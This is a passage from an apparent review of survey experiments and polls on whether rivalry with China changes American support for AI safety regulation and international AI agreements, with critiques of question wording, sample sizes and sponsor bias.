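Foreign ownership clearly made people less welcoming. In Zhang and Zu's main regression, which separates the effects of the different features, the effect is −0.58 with a standard error of 0.22, or about half the standard deviation of the answers. It is harder to tell whether it matters that the foreign owner is a competitor, because the pilot's figures conflict. Technology from a friendly country does 0.3 points better than technology from a competitor in the table, but 0.30 points worse in the regression. The ownership figures would match closely if the labels "friend" and "competitor" were swapped in one of the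 two (assuming that about half of the foreign owners were democracies). But a swap would not explain why the regression shows no effect of sophistication while the table shows a drop of 0.3 for advanced foreign products. In any case, the regression's difference between friends and competitors is less than twice its standard error. Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, which should settle the question.

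Even a clear result would not fill the gap in the evidence, because restricting foreign technology is a different policy from regulating one's own industry. A ban on a Chinese chatbot imposes no duty on an American company and may help it by removing a competitor. Someone who thinks the United States must win the race has reason to support the ban and to oppose safety rules for American developers. Respondents in the pilot could want the government both to restrict DeepSeek and to encourage ChatGPT, and the averages suggest that many leaned this way.

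Confusing the two policies could produce a misleading result in a future experiment. Suppose researchers show people a text about China's progress and then ask whether the government should "regulate AI more strictly". Some readers will think of Chinese apps that collect American data and may answer yes. Support for regulation will then appear to rise, even though nobody has become more willing to restrain American companies. To prevent this, the question has to specify whose AI the rules would cover. The wording "restrict or encourage" is also a problem, because a government can do both, for example by subsidizing a domestic technology and requiring safety tests for it.

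*Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, reports related evidence from Britain and Taiwan. Britons preferred to buy technology from friendly countries. People in Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced computer chips, became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary. This suggests that people who fear a rival may accept burdens on their own industry for the sake of security, which casts doubt on a common form of the race argument that assumes they will want to remove every such burden. If Americans came to see safety testing as protection against Chinese theft or sabotage, a rivalry message could make them more willing to accept the burden of it. However, Taiwan faces a far more direct threat than the United States, so the result may not apply to Americans.

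### Rivalry and personal data in China

An experiment in China offers the best evidence that rivalry can make people less guarded with their own country's companies. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded random groups of Chinese internet users either of the competition with the United States in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and strengthened their belief that data is a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI.

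The second finding suggests why the first occurred. If data helps Chinese companies compete, then sharing it contributes a little to the national effort, and refusing to share it seems unpatriotic. The American race argument has the same structure, but with safety rules in place of privacy. In both cases, competition makes it harder to justify protecting people from their own country's companies. Lee and colleagues think that nationalism explains the effect, because the effect was concentrated among men and people with a college education. This evidence is indirect, since men and graduates may also differ from other people in how much they know about the technology industry or worry about privacy.

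Larsen (2021), in *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, registered a target of 2,400 people before fieldwork began, with 250 to 300 in each group. Some groups were also to read about privacy violations by private companies. This lets researchers see whether a rivalry message still works on people who have just been reminded of what companies do with their data. An American version could do the same with a text about AI accidents.

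The result doesn't answer the question for Americans, for two reasons. First, handing over data is a private choice, and someone can freely share their own data while still wanting a strict privacy law for everybody. Second, Chinese respondents read about a stronger competitor that was punishing their country's companies, and an American who reads that the United States leads by a few months has less reason to feel wronged. Social pressure may also have affected the Chinese results, since a reminder of a conflict with a foreign power makes the patriotic answer more obvious, and respondents may have given it without changing what they would actually do.

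### Crisis scenarios and the ceiling problem

A few very small experiments have used more dramatic material than a news article. In one, with about 40 Americans, some participants imagined being president after an AI breakthrough in China and had to decide whether to order a preemptive military strike. In a companion experiment of the same size, participants answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded they would trust nobody. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes toward international cooperation on AI.

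Part of the reason is that attitudes had little room to rise, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control of such a system was already above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who already answers 7 cannot give a higher answer after reading a persuasive message, even if it makes them more convinced. If the control group averages 6.1, a message that moved every reader to 7 would show an effect of only 0.9.

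The small samples made this much worse. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of a difference is about 0.32. An effect therefore has to reach about 0.6 points, two-thirds of the distance to the top of the scale, to count as reliable. The experiments can't distinguish an ineffective message from a fairly effective one.

Support for cooperation started near 6, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a rise but not a large drop. No large drop appeared after the crisis scenario, even though it presented China as an imminent danger. About 90% of the conservatives who read the scenario authorized the strike, compared with 20% of the liberals, yet the two groups' attitudes toward cooperation were statistically indistinguishable. Those percentages probably represent nine of ten conservatives and two of ten liberals, which is too few people to estimate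 party differences. Still, at least a few people were willing to bomb China in the scenario and favored cooperating with it on AI afterward.

Agreement was near the ceiling partly because of what the statements said. Few people would want one country to have sole control of something immensely powerful, and respondents don't have to give anything up to agree. Questions that mention a drawback, like Zhang and Dafoe's statement about cooperation, leave more room for answers to vary. Researchers who expect high support can also ask about specific commitments that people are more likely to disagree on, such as allowing foreign inspectors in American data centers.

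A third small experiment avoided the ceiling by asking for predictions. Its 42 participants came from an online group interested in AI risk. About half first read a scenario in which China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI, then decided whether to attack. Everyone then estimated the chance that the United States and China would take four cooperative steps within a hundred years.

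| Cooperative step | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
| Mutual, robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher after the scenario, and a combined test gave a 4% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference. The scenario described Chinese aggression, so it might easily have made cooperation look hopeless instead. It may have convinced readers that the danger was great enough to bring the two governments together, or vivid stories about two countries and AI may make any event involving both seem more likely. The experimenter could have checked the second explanation by also asking about a hostile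 event, such as a cyberattack, and seeing whether that estimate rose too. Also, people who think a pause is more likely do not necessarily want one.

### When a mention of China adds nothing

*Africa? US? Or China?*, a draft paper by Yongzheng Li, tested three reasons for closer American engagement with Africa, a policy that most Americans know little about. Respondents read that the purpose was to counter China's influence there, to make Africa more prosperous, or to expand American influence. The China message did not raise support, although American politicians often treat "countering China" as a reason that will help sell almost any policy. The message about African prosperity did not raise support either, and the message about American influence lowered it.

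The public knew little about the policy, which should have made opinions easy to move, so the failure of the China message is informative. Readers may already have assumed that any large American program abroad was about China, and so learned nothing new from the message. Or they may have agreed that China is a problem without seeing why roads in Africa were the solution. Li also tested whether the message affected opinions of the policy indirectly, by changing beliefs about the threat from China, and found no such effect.

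A typical rivalry message about AI combines two appeals, that China must not win and that America must dominate. In Li's experiment, the first appeal had no effect on support, while the message about American influence reduced it. The two parts of a "stay ahead" message about AI could likewise have different effects, and researchers would have to test them separately to find out.

Across these experiments, rivalry persuades people most when it gives them a direct reason to support a specific proposal. For example, an adversary's weapons are a reason to build weapons, and competition that requires a lot of data is a reason to share data. Rivalry did not give people an equally direct reason to reject limits on military AI or to spend money in Africa, and opinion on those proposals did not change. This explanation came after the results and rests on few studies, some of them tiny, so it is a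 hypothesis that still needs testing.

If this is right, reminding Americans of the race may do little to change their support for domestic regulation unless they also believe that safety rules would slow American companies enough for them to lose the lead. The Chinese participants seem to have made the corresponding inference about data on their own, and Americans might do the same. An experiment could test this with three groups: one that reads nothing, one that reads only that China is close behind, and one that also reads that regulation would let China overtake the United States. If support fell only in the third group, that would mean the race argument persuades people through its claim about the effect of regulation, which opponents of the argument can dispute without denying that there is a race.

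## Experiments that vary the terms of AI rules and agreements

Conjoint experiments vary the policy itself rather than what people read about it. In one experiment, Americans strongly preferred AI rules meant for safety to rules meant for innovation, but had no preference on average between national and international rules. In another, people in six countries, including the United States and China, favored international agreements with many members, United Nations leadership and some means of enforcement.

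### From single choices to marginal means

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to compare pairs of proposals such as this one:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules should strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
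| Where the rules apply | National level | International level |

Someone who picks Proposal 1 may want safety, distrust technology firms or prefer national rules, and a single choice can't show which. Researchers therefore draw the features at random for each pair and collect thousands of choices. About half of the safety proposals and half of the innovation proposals then come from governments, and the rest come from firms. If safety proposals still win more often, the reason must be their purpose or chance, and chance has little effect across so many choices.

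When people have to choose, a feature's marginal mean is a simple share:

marginal mean = proposals with the feature that people chose ÷ proposals with the feature that people saw

Americans chose proposals aimed at safety about 58% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 42% of the time. If purpose made no difference, both figures (the marginal means) would be 50%, since respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair. The gap of 16.8 percentage points is the causal effect of purpose on a proposal's chance of being chosen.

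That gap understates how often Americans chose safety when the alternative was innovation. In many pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice couldn't show a preference between the two. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each could be paired with seven others, four of which had the opposite purpose. Dividing the 16.8-point gap by 4/7 gives a gap of about 29 points in the pairs where the purposes differed, which means Americans chose safety over innovation about 65% to 35%.

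Nobody in the experiment read that safety rules would let China take the lead. Arguments about regulation can matter a good deal. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a 2024 study of six countries, including the United States and China, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government rules. All three kinds could affect support for regulation, and the arguments about costs reduced it the most in most policy areas. Losing ground to China is one possible cost, so the race argument might well lower support too, though people may not react to a foreign rival as they do to other costs.

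### Safety, government and international rules in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A short text before each set described benefits and risks. The warfare text mentioned both battlefield advantages and arms races, so every respondent was briefly exposed to both sides of the race dispute.

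The table shows how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of winning, in percentage points. Chance could explain the figures in parentheses.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Technology firms instead of government | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | (+0.4) |
| China | (+1.3) | −10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
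| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | (+3.0) | (−1.6) | +5.4 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (+3.0) | +7.0 |
| All seven | +12.5 | −2.9 | +2.9 |

The choice between safety and innovation most resembles the American dispute, because people who use the race argument usually want the country to put speed first. Americans rejected that priority by a wide margin when nobody told them that China might benefit. By these estimates, they would choose an international safety proposal from governments about 60% of the time and a national innovation proposal from technology firms about 40% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the latter close to current American policy.

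However, people who care most about innovation may want no new rules at all, and no pair offered that option. "Regulation to strengthen innovation" is also a slightly odd idea, because many people think of regulation as protection. Some of the 16.8 points may therefore reflect a belief about what rules are for rather than a willingness to give up technological progress.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), which shows that they mostly didn't dislike both options. Across the seven countries, the estimated average rating ranged from about 4.5 for the least popular combination of features to 4.8 for the most popular, both above the midpoint of 4. Having to choose between two proposals turns even a mild preference into a win for one and a loss for the other, so the choice results don't mean that Americans would actively oppose a proposal that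 put innovation first.

The null result on whether Americans prefer national or international rules is more informative than those from the small experiments on China, because its 95% interval of about −0.9 to +1.7 points excludes all but a slight average preference either way. The average could still be near zero if some Americans prefer national rules and others prefer international ones.

Lundgren and Tallberg looked for such groups by asking respondents whether their countries should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. Across the seven countries, people who agreed preferred international AI rules, while people who disagreed had almost no preference. Many Americans agreed, so if Americans followed this pattern, their average preference for international rules should be clearly positive. Since it is close to zero, either American internationalists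 care less about international AI rules than internationalists elsewhere, or American nationalists prefer national rules. Only the second explanation implies organized opposition to a treaty. The published breakdown combines all seven countries and is consistent with both explanations.

China and the United States are the only countries in the study without a preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers have less reason to want such rules. This is plausible, but two countries are too few to support a general conclusion. Chinese respondents' preference for national rules could also reflect confidence in their own government, which would fit their strong preference for government over company rules.

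Across all countries, the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 in the workplace and 1.6 in policing. This public demand for international limits on military AI came mostly from countries that are not leading the AI race. Americans had no clear preference even about warfare, and Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules. These results give little reason to expect public opinion to push the United States and China toward an agreement on military AI.

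Opinions about whether rules should be international may also be fairly easy to change. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the last set of comparisons than in the first, a difference nearly as large as the average effect. The preference for safety did not change reliably. Perhaps thinking about several uses of AI made international rules seem more sensible, in which case a message might have a similar effect.

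### Ideology and elite status

Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg found only limited support for their prediction that people on the left would favor government rules more strongly. They measured ideology with three economic questions, about income equality, private ownership and government provision, and combined respondents from all seven countries. American Republicans and Democrats could still differ, especially over international agreements, which the economic questions don't cover.

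They also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had high incomes and held professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 who met none of these criteria. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite, and the effect of government rules was 8.6 points larger. The effect of international rules did not differ reliably between the groups.

Elite respondents appeared less concerned with safety than other respondents, but this gap may partly reflect differences between countries. The comparison combines all seven countries, and elite respondents probably come disproportionately from India and China. About 48% of Indian and 35% of Chinese respondents were in the high-income group, compared with 13% of Americans. Indian and Chinese respondents also had the weakest preferences for safety, and Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government rules.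 Comparing elite and other respondents within each country would show how much of the gap remains.

### Who joins, who leads and who enforces

"International level" is a vague description of an agreement. It leaves open whether China takes part, who writes the rules and what happens to a country that breaks them. Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, varied these terms in surveys of 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. Each proposal had four features:

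- membership: 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries
- leadership in writing the proposal: the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together
- enforcement: global, multilateral, domestic or none
- subject: user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general

Respondents in the combined sample most strongly preferred agreements with broad membership. People in all six countries preferred United Nations leadership, and respondents strongly supported some forms of enforcement. Among the possible topics for an agreement, they most favored user data.

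These results come from conference slides, and no full paper appears to have followed. The slides show the American results only in a chart, so no exact figure is public for how much American support for an agreement drops when China leads it. The charts for all six countries span roughly 40% to 55%, which suggests that no single feature determines people's choices in any of them.

Respondents may have had several reasons for preferring broad membership. Rules that cover 160 countries leave developers fewer places to escape to, and they may also seem fairer. An agreement among 160 countries also almost certainly includes both the United States and China, while one among 40 might leave out either. Gallego and colleagues did not vary China's membership separately, so it isn't clear how much of the preference comes from wanting to bind the rival.

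The leadership feature raises a related problem. Someone who reads that China leads an agreement learns that China wrote the proposal and that it is probably a party to it. An American might dislike the first fact and welcome the second. These reactions would partly cancel out and look like mild dislike of Chinese leadership. To separate them, researchers would have to vary who writes an agreement independently of who has to obey it.

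User data was a popular subject for agreements, even though respondents most often named weapons and job losses as their main concerns about AI. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect governance to work better for data. If so, people choose agreements partly by whether they seem achievable. In a rivalry, this could favor agreements on subjects that matter less to national power, because those are the ones people expect rivals to keep.

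### Trust in the rival as a leader

Surveys of trust help explain why an agreement's leader might matter. According to the summary of Xiaojun Li's talk *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), Li ran parallel surveys in the United States and China on who should lead global AI governance. Each public trusted its own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between.

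Given this pattern of trust, each country's favorite leader is the other's least favorite. A third party may be the only leader both publics can tolerate, even though it is neither's first choice. This would explain the preference for the United Nations that Gallego and colleagues found, but it is an inference, because Li did not randomize who led an agreement. People can also distrust China as a leader and still want it as a member so that the rules bind it.

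In both countries, people who saw AI as good for society and supported international cooperation trusted all the actors more, including the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits might therefore narrow the gap in trust. An experiment would have to test this, since trusting people may simply be more optimistic about technology and foreigners.

Americans may no longer see the United Nations as neutral. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Gallego and colleagues had finished their survey more than a year earlier. Americans who have since heard about this disagreement may see UN leadership as a Chinese preference, which would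 make it less useful as a compromise.

In a survey conducted before that dispute, many Americans were open to shared control of AI. In March and April 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026) asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who named an option chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. Yet 72% of all respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

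People more concerned about China were more likely to prefer American control. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. Concern was not reliably associated with choosing a multinational partnership. These are correlations, so they don't show that a rivalry message would move people toward American control. Also, "multinational partnership" could mean a group of American allies, which someone who fears China could easily support.

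### Climate agreements that include China

Experiments on climate agreements have varied China's membership directly. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer showed 3,007 Americans and 3,000 urban Chinese five pairs of climate agreements each in late 2016. The agreements varied in household cost, legal force, number of members, how decisions were made, compensation for affected areas and which large emitters took part.

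Both publics preferred agreements with more members, more large emitters, joint decisions and stronger legal force. Americans especially favored agreements that included China. They would accept the most popular combination of terms about 90% of the time and the least popular about 15% of the time.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer randomly assigned some participants to read about coal use in their own country and elsewhere before the comparisons, while a control group read nothing. This added message makes their experiment a useful model for research on AI. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became more supportive of including China and of agreements with formal legal force.

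A rivalry message about AI could work in the same way, making China's progress a reason to get China to sign an agreement. But coal differs from AI in relevant ways. China's emissions harm Americans whether or not anyone is racing, and the United States gains no military advantage by burning more coal. Power plants are also easier for other countries to observe than the training of an AI model. The coal message gave figures about energy use and did not mention broken promises or hostile intentions.

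The choice format also limits the conclusion in the paper's title. News that other countries were doing nothing could have made every agreement less attractive without changing which one people picked. There is some evidence against this, because Americans were less sensitive to household costs when they read that other countries' coal use was rising than when they read that it was falling, which doesn't suggest they were giving up. Including "no agreement" as a third option would have tested this directly.

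Other climate experiments suggest that what foreign countries do can affect support for rules at home. In *Domestic provision of global public goods*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) found in both the United States and China that other countries' behavior mattered, but only in some circumstances. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, which surveyed about 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, reports that people support a domestic carbon tax more when other countries adopt one too.

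If this carries over to AI, a parallel commitment by China could raise American support for domestic regulation. An experimenter could test this by describing the same American law to all respondents and telling a random half that China was adopting a matching one.

### Arms control and the fear of cheating

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI than coal is, because they are central to the military rivalry and a hidden violation could be dangerous. *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports a fall 2023 survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 88% favored negotiating a nuclear arms control treaty with China, including 93% of Democrats and about 85% of Republicans. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) summarizes a later survey of five countries, in which almost 90% approved of a new arms control deal with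 China.

These are poll results, and the American question was easy to agree with because negotiating commits a country to nothing and the question mentioned no downside. In 2018, about half of Americans agreed with Zhang and Dafoe's statement about AI cooperation, which mentioned that the United States might lose some advantages. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to read the 88% as support for whatever treaty the talks might produce.

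Few respondents knew much about existing treaties. Only 15% were sure what New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was about. Smetana and colleagues warn that politicians could therefore change opinion quite easily, citing the nuclear deal with Iran, which became a partisan issue despite being an arms control agreement.

The arguments that people found most convincing suggest how this might happen. The leading reason in favor of arms control was a lower risk of nuclear war. The leading reason against a deal with China was that China would cheat, which 39% chose, compared with 29% who chose the same objection for Russia. Another 22% chose China's behavior toward Taiwan and the United States. Only about one in ten thought the United States should accept no limits on its arsenal. Better terms can partly address the concern about cheating.

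### Terms that rivals might accept

People in the climate experiment and in Gallego and colleagues' experiment favored enforcement, the obvious answer to the fear of cheating. But neither experiment described what enforcement would involve for respondents' own country. A rule that lets inspectors into Chinese data centers would probably let them into American ones too. Americans who like enforcement because it restrains China might like it less after reading about foreign officials examining an American company's work.

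The case for including China is stronger than the case for any particular leader. Americans preferred climate agreements that included China, and broad membership was the most popular feature in the experiment on AI agreements. An agreement without China would also fail to answer the argument about a race with China. Leadership by a third party makes sense because Americans and Chinese people have little trust in each other's governments. But the evidence on it is weaker, because the exact American results are not public and the UN's role has since become disputed.

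The effect of each term probably also depends on the others. Enforcement may matter little in an agreement among allies and a great deal in one with China, but a marginal mean averages over both cases. An agreement that includes China but has no inspections might be less popular than one that leaves China out, even if people like both membership and inspections on average. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both China's membership and inspections and compares all four combinations.

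## Polls and message tests that mention falling behind China

Unlike the conjoint experiments, many polls include the race argument in their questions. In most of them, more Americans choose AI safety rules than speed, even after reading about the risk of falling behind. Americans are much more evenly divided on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries.

None of these polls is a randomized test of a message, because none had a control group that answered without the mention of China. They can still show how many people support a policy after hearing a particular objection to it, and how far Republicans and Democrats differ on the same question. Most of the sponsors want a particular result and choose the wording, so a result that goes against the sponsor's interest deserves extra weight.

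### Before and after two questions about China

The most direct poll evidence that the race argument works comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. Its *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from May 11 to 14, 2024. In the summary, the project warns that limits on American AI may let China take the lead.

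The pollsters first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that "put limits on its development". They then stated that slowing American AI "could lead to China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader" and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, rapid AI development at home or Chinese leadership. Next, they asked about trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. Finally, they repeated the opening question, adding the word "Now".

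| Group | Prefer speed, before and after | Prefer limits, before and after | See China's lead as the greater risk | Have no trust in the Party to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% → 33% | 66% → 50% | 43% | 74% |
| Republicans | 19% → 35% | 66% → 50% | 47% | 82% |
| Democrats | 24% → 36% | 64% → 50% | 37% | 66% |
| Independents | 14% → 26% | 67% → 51% | 45% | 74% |
| Generation Z | 34% → 35% | 55% → 53% | 23% | 30% |
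| Baby boomers and older | 14% → 30% | 73% → 52% | 49% | 89% |

The shift among the 2,000 people who answered both questions is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the China argument is only one possible cause. The first question mentioned no downside of limits, while the second introduced one. Respondents might have moved just as far after reading that limits would delay new medicines. In that case, the poll would show that support for limits weakens when people hear about any downside.

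The question about trust may also have contributed. Someone who has just answered that the Chinese Communist Party would break an agreement is likely to think that limits would bind only Americans. Some respondents may also have guessed what the pollsters wanted, since two questions about the Party followed by a repeated question are a fairly clear hint. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) notes about its own poll that attitudes often shift slightly during a survey, so the order of questions matters a great deal.

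The results by group don't settle whether the China argument caused the shift. Members of Generation Z were the least worried about Chinese leadership and barely changed their answers, as one would expect if it did. But they were also the group most in favor of speed and the most likely to call rapid development the greater risk (53%). This odd combination may mean that many of them answered carelessly, and careless answers would not shift much on average. Democrats were ten points less likely than Republicans to see China's lead as the greater risk, yet they moved toward speed by 12 points, compared with 16 among Republicans. That four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

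A control group that answered unrelated questions in between would have shown how much of the shift came from repeating the question. If support for limits in that group had fallen from 66% to 61% (an invented figure), the China questions would account for 11 of the 16 points. A third group that read about a different drawback of limits would have shown how much of that 11-point effect depended on China.

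The project's statement that 14% of Americans "changed their opinion in favor of rapid AI development" is also inaccurate. Fourteen points is the net change, so more than 14% may have switched to favoring rapid development while others switched away from it.

Even if the China argument caused the whole shift, a plurality of voters still preferred limits to rapid development, by 50% to 33%. At least about a tenth of all voters saw China's lead as the greater risk but did not choose rapid development, since 43% feared China's lead more and only 33% chose speed. America's New Majority Project, which sponsored the poll and worries about limits, acknowledges in its summary that rapid development "is still a minority position".

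The 74% who had no trust in the Party to comply may still have supported an agreement. The question did not mention inspections or penalties, and people who expect cheating may want both. In the arms control survey reported by Smetana and colleagues, cheating was the leading objection to a deal with China, but 88% favored negotiating one.

A second before-and-after poll found a much smaller shift. TechNet, a technology industry group, wants one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from November 22 to 24, 2025. At first, 71% preferred a single national policy to 50 state policies. Respondents then considered many arguments, nearly all in favor of a national policy. Several were about China, including one that state laws might make it harder to "beat adversaries like China". When Morning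 Consult repeated the question, 75% preferred a national policy.

This result suggests that asking people twice does not by itself produce large shifts, even when the repeated question begins with a reminder that people sometimes change their minds. That makes it a little more likely that the China questions caused much of the 14-point rise in the earlier poll. But TechNet first asked its question after several others about the race with China, so the argument may already have influenced the answers. Support also had less room to rise, since 71% already agreed. And a single national policy can be strict or lenient, so the poll does not measure support for weaker rules. TechNet's list of findings gives only the later figure of 75%, without mentioning that it came after the arguments.

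### Safety rules at the cost of speed or the lead

In most polls that state a trade-off between AI rules and staying ahead of China, a majority favors the rules. Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority chose stricter AI rules even if this might mean ceding America's lead to China. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favored stricter rules than opposed them.

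Change Research had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025, about stricter rules that could make American companies less competitive globally. Majorities in every party preferred the rules. In the same survey, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead but mostly choose safety when they have to pick one. This is a fair reading, but the loss of competitiveness was only a possibility, so respondents could have chosen stricter rules because they doubted that the rules would make America lose its lead.

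Gallup found a larger majority with a question that did not name China, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology. Eighty percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. This result is more convincing because the sponsor's main interest is competition. But "maintain" suggests keeping existing rules, which is easier to accept than making them stricter. Slower development also doesn't necessarily mean China would win.

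The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, published a similar result in 2024. The institute surveyed 1,040 Americans that June, TIME reported, and 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent could have chosen it out of fear of China.

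In another question in that poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop every country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to outpace China by building such AI as fast as possible. The more popular option relied on American power to enforce restraint, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept restraint if it reduced that power.

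The AI Policy Institute asked about competition again in June 2026, in a survey of 1,007 likely voters (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents read that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors", while some officials feared releasing the most advanced models without review. They preferred focusing on safety review to helping companies develop AI quickly, by 69% to 19%. The choice was lopsided because the option for review listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as reasons, while the option for speed did not describe what might happen if America fell behind.

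People's answers also depend heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% wanted to ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers without AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was data centers with safety rules. Most trade-off questions about the race use "as fast as possible" as the alternative to rules. A more moderate option, such as rules light enough to keep America ahead, might win far more support.

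The institute overstates how hard it tested support for regulation. It writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but its most lopsided result, 78% for mandatory standards and 8% for no regulation, came from a question that mentioned neither China nor slower development. When a question included the objection that federal testing could slow American AI, 59% supported testing. The two questions also covered different policies, so the 19-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of the objection, but the 59% figure is better evidence of support for regulation when people hear the race argument.

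In September 2026, a Politico poll asked about slowing down AI, a harsher trade-off than stricter rules. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead over other countries.

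The split does not show that opinion had turned against regulation since April. A person can want companies to test their models, expect testing to add a few weeks, and still reject a general slowdown. Politico also ran its poll during the public dispute between Trump and Anthropic's head over slowing down. The 63% figure also needs careful reading, because someone who sees a real possibility of disaster may still think it unlikely, or may fear it more if China is in charge.

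### How much people value the lead

A question about giving up America's lead presupposes that America has one, but few Americans believe it does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, reports that 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China. Three times as many thought China was more advanced, 18% called the two countries equal, and 33% were unsure. People who think China is already ahead may believe that rules that would "cede the lead" give up nothing, or they may see such rules as surrender in a race that America could still win.

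Wording may affect even this basic belief. In TechNet's November 2025 poll, 48% named the United States as the leader of the race and 25% named China. TechNet surveyed registered voters, while Pew surveyed all adults seven months later, so a change in opinion or the different samples could explain the difference. But the questions also differed. TechNet asked respondents to pick one leader from a list of countries, while Pew offered "equally advanced" as an answer. The word "race" may have made TechNet's respondents think of famous American companies, while Pew's question about how advanced each country is may have made people think of Chinese technology in general.

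Estimates of how much Americans value U.S. leadership in AI depend on the response scale. In Pew's survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports 72%, but this includes every score from 6 to 10 on a scale that starts at 0. A person who chose 6 would probably have answered "somewhat important" in Pew's survey, so the two results are fairly close when compared with the 77% of Pew's respondents who considered leadership at least somewhat important.

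RAND, a policy research organization that says it started the project independently, concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority". Its survey did not establish this, because respondents rated the importance of the race on its own and did not rank it against other priorities. In the same survey, 78% gave a score of 6 or more to the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, slightly more than for American leadership.

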